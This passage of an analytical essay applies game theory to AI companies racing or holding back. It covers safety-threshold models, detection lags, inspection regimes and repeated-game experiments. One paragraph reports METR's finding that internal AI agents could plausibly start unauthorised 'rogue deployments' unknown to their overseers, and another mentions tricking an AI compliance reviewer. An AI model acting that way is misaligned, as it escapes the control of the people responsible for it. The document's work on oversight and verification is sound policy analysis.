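Reaching AGI first may not end the game, because rivals could copy the winner's methods, buy access to its AI or arrive a few months later, and then compete with it as they do now. *To regulate or not* models AGI as the finish line of one race, but concedes that reaching it will probably require solving several problems, each with its own race and timetable. In that case, developers would compete for several smaller prizes and could punish racing after each one.

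Coming first is also worth less if the lead fades. In Abraham and colleagues' example, with x = 0.3 and c = 10, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma only if coming first is worth at least 50 more than coming second. If rivals caught up soon enough to cut the difference from 80 to 40, the game would be a stag hunt, and countries that trusted each other would hold back without any threat.

The effect is just as strong in the quarterly example. With a prize of 1,000, restraint failed once the chance of AGI in each quarter went above 8%. If an AGI has only a 50% chance of giving its owner a decisive lead, and competition otherwise continues as before, that limit doubles to 16%. If the chance of a decisive lead is only 10%, the limit rises to 79%. Two developers that agree on when AGI will arrive can therefore have opposite incentives if one expects it to settle the contest and the other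 expects competition to continue.

The short leads of 2026 are some evidence for the second view. But those who expect a decisive lead usually expect it to emerge after AI takes over the research that improves it. The company in front might then improve faster than its pursuers, and a three-month gap could widen. Leads between companies whose research still depends largely on people cannot show whether that would happen.

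## Can shared fear of disaster hold rivals back?

In an ordinary repeated game, developers hold back because they fear retaliation. A disaster that would ruin them all might also deter them, but in Tan's model the size of the disaster made no difference to who wanted to go first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published in September 2026, reaches a more hopeful result by modeling two companies that can change speed at any moment.

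### A moving safety threshold

Each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger until one company passes the threshold. After that, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. The *hazard rate*, the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet, stays the same or rises as the leader moves further ahead of the threshold.

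The danger depends only on the leader's position, so a second company that crosses the threshold adds none. Pausing does not end the danger at once, because existing systems remain risky until safety catches up. Restraint here means never getting ahead of safety. Two companies level with the threshold do this by advancing with it at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

At full speed, a company's own progress makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's progress makes that profit shrink at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both companies gain when they advance together. In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. Profits then grow at a rate of 1 if both companies race and 0.5 if both show restraint. If one holds back while its rival races, its profit doesn't grow, because its own progress adds 1 and its rival's subtracts 1.

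These rates are per period, and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3 per period. If a company discounted at 10% a year, one period would last 30 years, and a rate of 1 per period would be about 3.3% a year. The numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for AI companies.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Suppose first that the companies all start at the threshold, each makes one permanent choice between restraint and racing, and the hazard is the same at any distance past the threshold. The paper's profit formula then gives the payoffs below. A payoff of 0.4 means that all future profits are worth 0.4 periods of today's profit, or 12 years of it on the scale just given.

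| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Stag hunt |

Now let the companies respond to each other. If one breaks away when the hazard is 0.9, it no longer gets 0.417, because its rival speeds up at once and both end up with 0.345. That is less than the 0.4 from joint restraint, so the temptation has gone and the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. (If rivals notice late, some of the temptation returns.)

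Real danger probably grows with distance from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with an *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the companies as it is under the changing hazard. In their example the hazard starts at zero and passes 3 after one period of racing, but the effective hazard is only 0.9, because the companies care most about the early part of the race.

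The effective hazard can fall in three regions, separated by two cutoffs:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here,** permanent restraint from a tie at the threshold cannot last. Either company can race and be sure of at least the payoff from joint racing, which is higher than the payoff from joint restraint.
- **Between that and (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 here,** both racing and pacing are equilibria. Inside the region both companies prefer pacing, but neither wants to hold back against a rival that always races.
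- **Above (1 − g)α,** the pacing strategy is still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not. A company with a lead would sooner stay at the threshold for a while, even knowing that its rival will keep racing.

Both cutoffs come from comparing danger with lost growth. A company that holds back slows down by 1 − g. If it slows down alone, it loses α in profit growth for each unit of speed it gives up. If both companies slow down, each loses only α − β per unit, because its rival's progress also hurts it less.

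The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is widest when companies mainly take business from each other. If β were 1.8 instead of 1, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and the upper one would stay at 1.0. Even a slight danger would then make joint restraint worthwhile, but only a danger ten times as large would rule out universal racing.

The result for the top region is less obvious when the companies are level. If one company slows down and its rival races on, the danger doesn't fall, because the rival becomes the leader. But the rival, alone in front, can avoid disaster by stopping at the threshold, so its threat to race regardless may not be believable. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any date in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The limit applies to companies that start level on the threshold, if their discount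 rate is above α and safety advances at more than half of top speed.

### Slowing down alone

In the middle region, a leader's best move depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is exactly on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival, with an effective hazard of 0.9. Its future profits are worth 0.3448 if it races immediately, and 0.3396 if it moves at the safe speed until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway. Slowing down is a mistake against this rival because the leader gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

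The mistake lowers the company's value by only about 1.5%. If the rival instead also slowed down after catching up, slowing down would be worth 0.370 under the same formulas, a gain of about 7%. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will do the same.

The leader may have little evidence about whether a rival will show restraint. Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races until it catches up, because it adds no danger while it trails. Until then it behaves exactly like a company that will never show restraint, so the leader learns which kind of rival it faces only after losing its lead.

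Pacing also includes a way to repair a breach. If one company moves ahead of both its rival and the threshold, but not too far, it pauses until the rival catches up, and then both wait for safety. This resembles the penance that Farrell and Maskin proposed.

However, the strategy does not lead to restraint if the companies are already far beyond the safety threshold. Waiting would then mean a long spell of danger and lost growth, so they race on. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers above, two companies level with each other would wait for safety only if it could catch up within about 0.12 periods, or a little under four years on the 30-year scale.

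### What makes restraint easier

A higher hazard favours restraint because a company in front, unlike Tan's players, can avoid the danger by slowing down.

Faster safety progress also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4, because companies that stay behind the threshold give up less growth. But faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because a racing company does not get as far ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect outweighs the second as long as the hazard does not rise faster and faster with distance. Universal racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

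Patience helps here because a race becomes more dangerous as it goes on. In the ordinary repeated game it helps because retaliation comes later, but here retaliation is immediate. If the companies in the example discounted the future twice as heavily, the effective hazard of the same danger would fall from 0.9 to about 0.53, which is barely enough for restraint. If the hazard were the same everywhere beyond the threshold, patience would not affect either cutoff.

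### When grim trigger works

Companies can also sustain pacing with grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh show when this works for a wider range of profit formulas, including ones that differ between the companies. The hazard must never rise above (1 − g)α, where α is now the least that a company's own progress adds to its profit growth. Within that limit, a company that slowed down during a race would lose more profit than it could save by reducing the danger, so the threat to race is credible. Grim trigger then sustains permanent restraint from a tie at the threshold if and only if each company would always prefer joint restraint to joint racing from there on.

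With the original profit formula, that condition is the same as the lower cutoff, so grim trigger cannot produce restraint at any level of danger where the pacing strategy fails. If the hazard can rise without limit, as in the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the result about grim trigger does not apply, but the pacing strategy still works.

Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint, finding that a joint pledge to slow down would not hold because each company would gain by speeding up again. In Gan's model, companies choose one pace and keep it, so they cannot retaliate as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's. Each company also adds to the danger, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model all the danger comes from the leader. The ability to retaliate matters more for the pledge, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide if AI companies can see and respond to each other's moves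 quickly.

### Who moves the threshold?

The assumption that the safety threshold advances by itself at a known speed simplifies the mathematics but is hard to believe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster. One such choice is how much to spend on safety. A company that slows its capability research could move people and computing power to safety work, which would raise g and make further restraint easier. But if everyone benefits from that work, each company would like its rivals to pay for it.

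The opposite problem arises if safety does not improve during a pause. In Gan's model, delay reduces risk only because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. Without that, slowing down just prolongs the companies' exposure to danger, and even a rule binding all of them would not slow them. Gan also allows that stronger models may change how productive safety research is. If researchers could learn to control advanced systems only by building them, the threshold would stop moving soon after the companies paused.

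People who favour slowing down also disagree about g. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026) expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. If g were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would rise to 0.9 and 1.8. The danger would then have to be nearly twice as great for restraint to be worthwhile, because the companies would be making almost no progress.

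In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies also know exactly where the threshold is. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) found that when countries know what level of emissions would trigger a catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs, a treaty can easily keep them below that level. When they don't know the level, cooperation typically collapses, although uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't have this effect. A likely reason is that a country near a known threshold can see that a little more pollution would ruin everyone, including itself. If nobody knows where the threshold is, a little more pollution adds only a little risk, and other countries bear most of it.

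The analogy is imperfect, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI companies could hold back even when the danger begins gradually. But they would need to agree on what counts as crossing the threshold. Otherwise one company could believe it was holding back while the other thought it was racing and raced too.

### Motives other than profit

The companies in the model care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to society would find restraint easier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". If that is true, Anthropic would hold back at a lower level of danger than the formulas suggest.

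Other motives encourage racing. In the sequel Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. For someone who thinks this, a rival's progress does more harm than lost sales alone, which amounts to a higher β. That widens the region in which companies would prefer joint restraint but may still race. The model also leaves out any large prize for reaching AGI first.

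Even companies that fear disaster may prefer to take some risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is constant and profits from racing grow fast enough, the middle region has an equilibrium in which the companies take turns developing beyond the threshold. Both earn more this way than in the equilibrium of permanent restraint. The public would have good reason to prefer permanent restraint because it bears part of the danger.

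### When companies disagree about the danger

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Gan cites a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development runs at full speed, a forecasting group's estimate of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher's estimate is 5% to 10%. These are estimates of different things, but two companies whose views differed this much could easily be in different regions.

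Suppose that, in the example's market, company A thinks the hazard is a constant 0.9 and company B thinks it is 0.3. B then values joint racing at 0.435 and joint restraint at 0.400, so it races. A also races if it understands what B believes.

The two companies need not agree exactly on the hazard. If B thought it was 0.6, joint racing would be worth 0.385 to B, and both companies could still hold back. Restraint therefore depends on the less worried company. Evidence that persuades this company to take the danger more seriously can change the outcome, while further alarming a company that is already worried may not.

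A third company that ignored the danger would cause the same problem as B. Once it was in front, the others would lose profits by staying behind it without making anyone safer. Before it caught up, their choice would resemble the one between 0.3396 and 0.3448. In the middle region, leaders that expected it to race regardless would race to keep their lead. In the top region alone, they would wait at the threshold until it caught up.

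How much time that gave them would depend on their lead. Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If safety advanced at half of top speed and the follower raced, a lead of 6 to 12 months of full-speed progress would last 12 to 24 months, far less than the many years Lifland thinks are necessary. A careless follower matters only if it has the computing power to exceed speed g, because otherwise it would never catch up.

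It can be hard to tell whether a company that rejects coordination is ignoring the danger. When other AI leaders called for a joint slowdown in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that each company already has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026), he added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, without first asking others to do the same. In the model, a company might talk this way because it thinks the danger is small, in which case its rivals would want to race. It might also do so because it thinks the danger is large enough to make a leader slow down unprompted, in which case its rivals could hold back too.

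## How closely must rivals watch each other?

The two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* normally see each other's progress at once, so one can respond before the other gains anything by breaking away. Real developers do much of their work in private. The *detection lag* is the time between when a developer starts racing and when its rivals find out. A developer gains more from racing when this lag is longer.

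### How long can racing go unseen?

Suppose a rival plays grim trigger but notices racing only after L rounds. A developer that races gets T in each of those L rounds and P in every round after that, so racing is worth

T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L × P/(1 − δ).

Endless restraint is worth R/(1 − δ), as before. Restraint is at least as good when

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Under grim trigger, restraint holds if δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where L is the number of rounds a developer can race before its rival responds. If L is 1, this is the ordinary condition for grim trigger. With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the right side is 0.5. For a developer with a discount factor δ of 0.9, δ^6 is 0.53 and δ^7 is 0.48, so restraint holds with a lag of six rounds but not seven. Raising T, the temptation to race, shortens the lag at which restraint still holds. If T were 11, the right side would be 0.8,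 and the same developer would race if it could go unseen for three rounds.

Slow detection therefore has the same effect as impatience. In the earlier example, developers decided once a quarter and their investors wanted a 10% annual return. Restraint held unless the race had more than a 49% chance of ending in any given quarter. That limit falls to 28% if rivals need two quarters to notice racing, and to 14% if they need a year.

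Rivals do not have to catch every breach. Suppose that in each round of racing they have a chance d of noticing. Restraint is then at least as good as racing when

d ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

With a δ of 0.9 and the usual payoffs, an 11% chance of detection per round is enough to deter racing. Racing would then go undetected for nine rounds on average, compared with the six rounds allowed under a fixed lag. The average can be longer because a developer that might be caught in the first round cannot count on having all nine. These results assume that no developer can win the whole contest before its rivals detect its racing.

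### False alarms

Rivals can also see racing where there is none. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels whose members see the market price but not each other's sales. A low price may mean that someone is cheating or only that demand is weak. In their model, the firms respond to any price below a set level with a price war of fixed length, then return to cooperation. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows that, but weak demand still sets off price wars. If the firms ignored low prices, each would have a reason to cheat.

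The same reasoning applies to two AI developers that rely on a public but unreliable sign of racing, such as press reports. Suppose reports appear in 60% of the rounds in which one developer races and in 10% of the rounds in which neither does. With a δ of 0.9 and the usual payoffs, three rounds of joint racing after each report are too few to deter a breach, and four are just enough. With four, the developers spend an average of four rounds racing for every ten they spend holding back, although neither has broken the agreement. Their average payoff, with later rounds counting for less, is 2.5 instead of 3. If they punished each report by racing forever, it would be about 2.1. If false reports appeared in only 2% of rounds, three rounds of punishment would be enough and the average payoff would be 2.9.

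AI developers also lack a shared signal like the price in Green and Porter's model, which lets every firm know when a price war has started and when it should end. Developers hear different rumours, so one that hasn't heard the rumour its rival is acting on will mistake the rival's punishment for unprovoked racing. Each round of mistaken racing may also bring a disaster closer, whereas a price war costs the firms only money.

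### Models that rivals have not seen

A company can train a model months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which each new model stays hidden, and brings neither profit nor danger, until the company deploys it after a fixed lag. A company that abandons pacing can develop at full speed for the whole lag before its rival notices. By the time the rival responds, the first company has a lead that it keeps for as long as both race.

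How much this matters depends on the danger. The paper's formulas give the following results for the market in the last section, assuming the hazard is the same at any distance past the safety threshold.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 periods |
| 0.75 | 0.27 periods |
| 0.9 | 0.61 periods |
| 1.0 or more | any lag |

Detection decides the outcome only at intermediate hazards, where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. Watching cannot help at lower hazards, where the game is a deadlock. At higher hazards the game is a stag hunt, and racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if the rival never finds out, so watching is not needed to deter cheating.

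The lags are long in calendar time because everything in the example moves slowly. On the scale used earlier, 0.61 periods would be 18 years. The pattern is more useful than the numbers. When the hazard rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the tolerable lag becomes about seven times as long, so companies that take the danger seriously can tolerate much longer delays in learning what their rivals are doing than companies that are barely worried. However, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

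The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful, since companies use their best models internally before releasing them. If a hidden model can cause a disaster, rivals face a danger they do not know about and cannot respond to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

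### When stopping is final

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), examines a harsher case. Two companies advance at full speed until they decide to stop, and neither can restart after stopping. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when the last company stops. Both then keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each company sees at once when the other stops, the frontier ends up between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the point at which a company would stop if its rival had never started. The ceiling is the point at which a company would no longer go on alone after its rival stopped level with it. Below the ceiling, the company would go on because its progress would raise its profit at a faster rate than it raises the hazard. At the ceiling the two rates are equal. Neither company goes further, because each knows that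 if it stops there, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. In one of the paper's examples, where better technology lowers the costs of two competing producers, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59, so the bounds can be close together.

Perfect information thus rules out an endless race, but the companies still race further than is good for them. Suppose again that a company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, that its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β, and that the hazard rises as they advance. They stop when the hazard reaches α, but both would have been better off stopping together when it reached α − β. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, they stop at a hazard of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Stopping is permanent here, so a company cannot threaten to restart. Fudenberg and Koh note that if stopping were reversible, such threats could make companies stop sooner, but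 could also keep them racing past the ceiling.

Now suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive. A company that stops first stands still while its rival, unaware, takes its customers and keeps the danger alive. In the paper's main example the hazard is a constant 1, the discount rate is 0.1, and α and β are as above. If the unit of time is a year, joint racing has a 63% chance of ending in disaster within a year. Racing forever is worth 1.2 years of current profit to each company, and stopping together is worth 10. Even so, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

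(λ − α + β)/(rα),

where λ is the hazard and r the discount rate. Here that is 15 years. The figure is high because the danger is extreme. If the hazard were only just above 0.5, the lowest level at which the companies would stop at once under perfect information, the limit would be five years.

When news travels faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both companies stopping, but each would like the other to stop first. But the reward for holding out is limited. With an average delay of a tenth of a year, the company that stops second ends up about 0.6 years of profit better off than the one that stops first, while racing on together for that tenth of a year costs each company about 0.75 years of profit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

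### When faster news makes stopping harder

So far, each company has been sure that its rival would stop if stopping were in the rival's interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a company may be reckless, meaning that it will never stop, and that its rival cannot tell whether it is. Their results depend on how likely each company thinks its rival is to be reasonable.

- **With low trust,** every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
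- **With medium trust,** reasonable companies may stop immediately, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- **With high trust,** reasonable companies can still stop immediately, and there is a limit on the chance that two of them race forever. If the odds that a rival is reasonable are twice the minimum for this zone, the chance is at most one quarter.

The borders of these zones move as news gets faster, because faster news affects the two ways of stopping differently. The companies can stop together at an agreed moment, without waiting for proof that the other has stopped, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow when it finds out. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, since a reasonable rival will follow sooner. But it also means a company loses less by ignoring the agreed moment and racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both companies do this,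 neither stops.

Each way of stopping works only if a rival is likely enough to be reasonable. The table shows the minimum chance required for each, using the numbers from the last example. The final column is for companies that put the chance that a rival is reasonable at 8.3%.

| Average delay | To stop together | To stop first | Result at 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% | Stop together or race forever |
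| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% | Race forever |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | Race forever |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | One may stop first |

Cutting the delay from four years to two removes the only chance of stopping, which returns only when the delay is well under a year. Even in the last row, the companies are barely past the threshold at 8.3%, and two reasonable ones might still race forever with a probability of up to 90%.

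This warning about half-measures applies only to a narrow range. In the example, faster news does harm only if each company thinks there is between about a 7% and a 12% chance that the other is reasonable. Above that range, it only makes an endless race less likely. Companies need so little trust in the example because racing is almost certain to end in disaster within a few years. If the danger were smaller, they would need to trust each other more, and faster news could do harm over a different range.

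### Knowing what a rival can do and what it is doing

Most of these results favour openness, but Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. In their model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot respond to what a rival then does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies instead learn whether a rival has stopped and can adjust their own behaviour in response.

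If developers have agreed on a limit, a rival's capability is evidence of its conduct, because a model well above the limit shows that the rival has been racing. Without an agreement, it shows only who is ahead, which may lead close rivals to cut corners on safety. Publishing everyone's internal test scores before there is an agreement could therefore make a race worse. Once there is one, an inspector could report that a company is within the limit without revealing how close it is.

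*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes one way to do this. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and give inspectors only its findings about compliance, such as that some piece of code contains a forbidden training method. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

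### What inspectors might give away

Inspection can fail even when both sides want an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own side could use the information to attack or overtake the inspected country. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides do not reach a deal.

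In their model, if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, a state that cheated would face the same response as if there had never been a deal, so it would gain nothing by signing and then cheating. The monitoring need not be perfect, because keeping to the deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race. This reasoning applies less well to AI if developers that hold back lose the ability to speed up again. A company that has moved its researchers to other work or cancelled its chip orders could be worse off after a rival's breach than if it had never agreed to slow down.

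Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three very different settings. Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow its government. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

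The trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick, hard to tell from civilian work, and located near other secrets. Much of AI development fits that description. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector who could tell the difference might also learn the methods that give a company its lead. The number and location of the chips reveal much less, so rivals can hope to agree on limits to large data centres sooner than on limits to research.

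### What rivals can see in 2026

The best look inside the companies so far comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. This is a further reason to doubt that unreleased models are harmless.

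The exercise shows that companies will let an outsider see what they have not released, but it was not designed to show rivals whether anyone was racing. Any company could leave without the public knowing, and each could remove its own private information from the report. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. This may have kept the report from intensifying competition over capability, but a company deciding whether to hold back needs information about each rival.

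The timing is a problem too. METR's assessment ended in mid-March, the report came out in May, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A company that began racing just after the assessment could have continued for about nine months before METR looked again. In the quarterly example, a lag of three quarters means that restraint fails if the chance of the race ending in any given quarter is above 19%.

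Governments can watch data centres from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for checking compliance with international AI agreements. It concludes that satellites and other methods can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent in other chips. Such a facility uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A facility with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

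The 10,000 figure rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a state trying to hide a facility can also conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Sales records help limit how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for.

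A hidden site at the lower end of that range, with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their nominal speed, could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in three months. That exceeds the strictest limit on a single training run in two of the four proposals that set one (10^24 and 10^25), but not in the other two (10^27). Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires, so a limit would have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

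Finding a data centre does not show what it is being used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips, so that both sides could later check the owner's account of what the cluster did. The device is a schematic design, not a working system. Developers might also evade a limit by dividing a training run among several providers, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to splitting bank transfers to keep each below the reporting threshold.

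Research is the hardest activity to observe. Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these techniques with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known monitoring method could find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers must eventually test them on a scale that is easier to detect. People are easier to track, since there are only some tens of thousands with the relevant skills, Scher estimates. Scher's list of 28 possible monitoring methods therefore includes rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, and permanent inspectors like those the American nuclear regulator has stationed at power plants since 1978. Some of the 28 are not ready to use.

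### What a promise to slow down could depend on

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered, "I think so." The usefulness of such a promise depends on how well a company can tell what the others have done.

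| What rivals could check | How soon they could see it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | On release, perhaps months after training | Anything kept for internal use |
| New large data centres | During construction | What the chips are used for |
| Large training runs at declared sites | Quickly, with inspectors or recording devices in place | Hidden sites and divided runs |
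| Internal models, through an outside evaluator | As often as the evaluator reports | Whatever the company withholds |
| Small research experiments | Perhaps never, without a whistleblower | Most of them |

Releases are a poor way to check whether a company is keeping a promise to hold back. They come late, and a company that releases nothing may still be racing in private. Data centres are better evidence for governments, which can watch each other's without permission, but they change too slowly to show whether a company paused last month.

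Among companies, a promise about large training runs looks the most practical. Each company could promise not to start a run above an agreed size as long as evaluators inside its rivals reported every month that the rivals had not done so either. Monthly reports would keep the delay in detecting a violation short, and the evaluators would need to disclose only a yes or a no. If a company withdrew an evaluator's access, the evaluator would have to announce it at once, which would prevent the silent exit that METR allowed. To limit the harm from false alarms, the other companies could ask for a second check before responding, and then resume development only for a fixed time.

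Such a promise would not restrict small-scale research, so models could still improve within the size limit. Rivals would also have to accept each other's evaluators. American companies have already given METR access, but an arrangement that included Chinese developers would need inspectors whom both governments trusted with the companies' secrets.

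## What do people and AI models do in these games?

Under the folk theorem, rivals can hold back forever or race forever, so economists pay people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and see which they do. In a typical experiment, a computer pairs two strangers, and after each round a random draw decides whether they play another. A 75% chance of another round acts as a discount factor δ of 0.75. When the game ends, each player gets a new partner and starts again.

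### Beginners and experienced players

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled 15 such studies, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. It used this data to estimate how many people would cooperate in the first round of a game with payoffs equivalent to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Chance of another round | A player's first game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
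|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The prospect of meeting again has little effect on beginners but a large effect on experienced players. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found that repetition had only a modest effect because people played just one game under each set of conditions.

AI developers' situation is closer to the first column than the last. Their executives have competed in other markets, but none has been through several races to AGI and learned from how they ended.

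Luck also affects what people learn. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that participants were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a game if their previous partner had done so, even though they were usually facing a different partner. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game that happened to last 15 rounds than after one that lasted five.

### Why reaching the threshold is not enough

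In the pooled data, people cooperated much more often when δ reached the grim trigger threshold, (T − R)/(T − P). By the seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round when δ was at or above the threshold, and 14% when it was below. Dal Bó and Fréchette had already concluded in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that experienced players cooperate only when cooperation can be an equilibrium.

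But 49% is far from everyone, and results vary widely around that average. Much of the variation depends on S, the payoff from holding back alone, which does not appear in the threshold formula. The next table compares four games with a 75% chance of another round. With payoffs rescaled so that T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5 in all four, and only S differs. The middle column gives the lowest chance of facing a grim trigger player, rather than one who always defects, at which cooperating does at least as well as defecting.

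| S | Trust required | Cooperated in the first round of the seventh game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 59% |
| 0 | 20% | 54% |
| −1 | 33% | 40% |
| −15 | 80% | 0% |

These games come from different laboratories, and only 20 people played the last one, so the small differences mean little. The overall pattern is what you would expect from people who are unsure of their partners. People often defect even when cooperating is the better choice against a partner who is as likely to defect as not. In two games with an 87.5% chance of another round, cooperation was 86% when the trust required was 5%, and 30% when it was 35%.

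A developer that expects to lose permanently if it alone holds back has a very low S. To keep cooperating, it would need far more patience, or far more trust in its rivals, than the threshold implies.

The experiments support the theory's account of cooperation, in which the threat of retaliation sustains it. Researchers had identified the strategies people used in 17 sets of conditions. In 15 of these, three simple strategies made up most of those used: always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally, and most people who cooperated were prepared to retaliate.

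### Playing with mistakes

In those games, players always knew what their partners had chosen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had a computer reverse some of the moves. A player saw the partner's move but not whether the partner had intended it. The 384 participants played at Harvard and earned an average of $22 for about 90 minutes.

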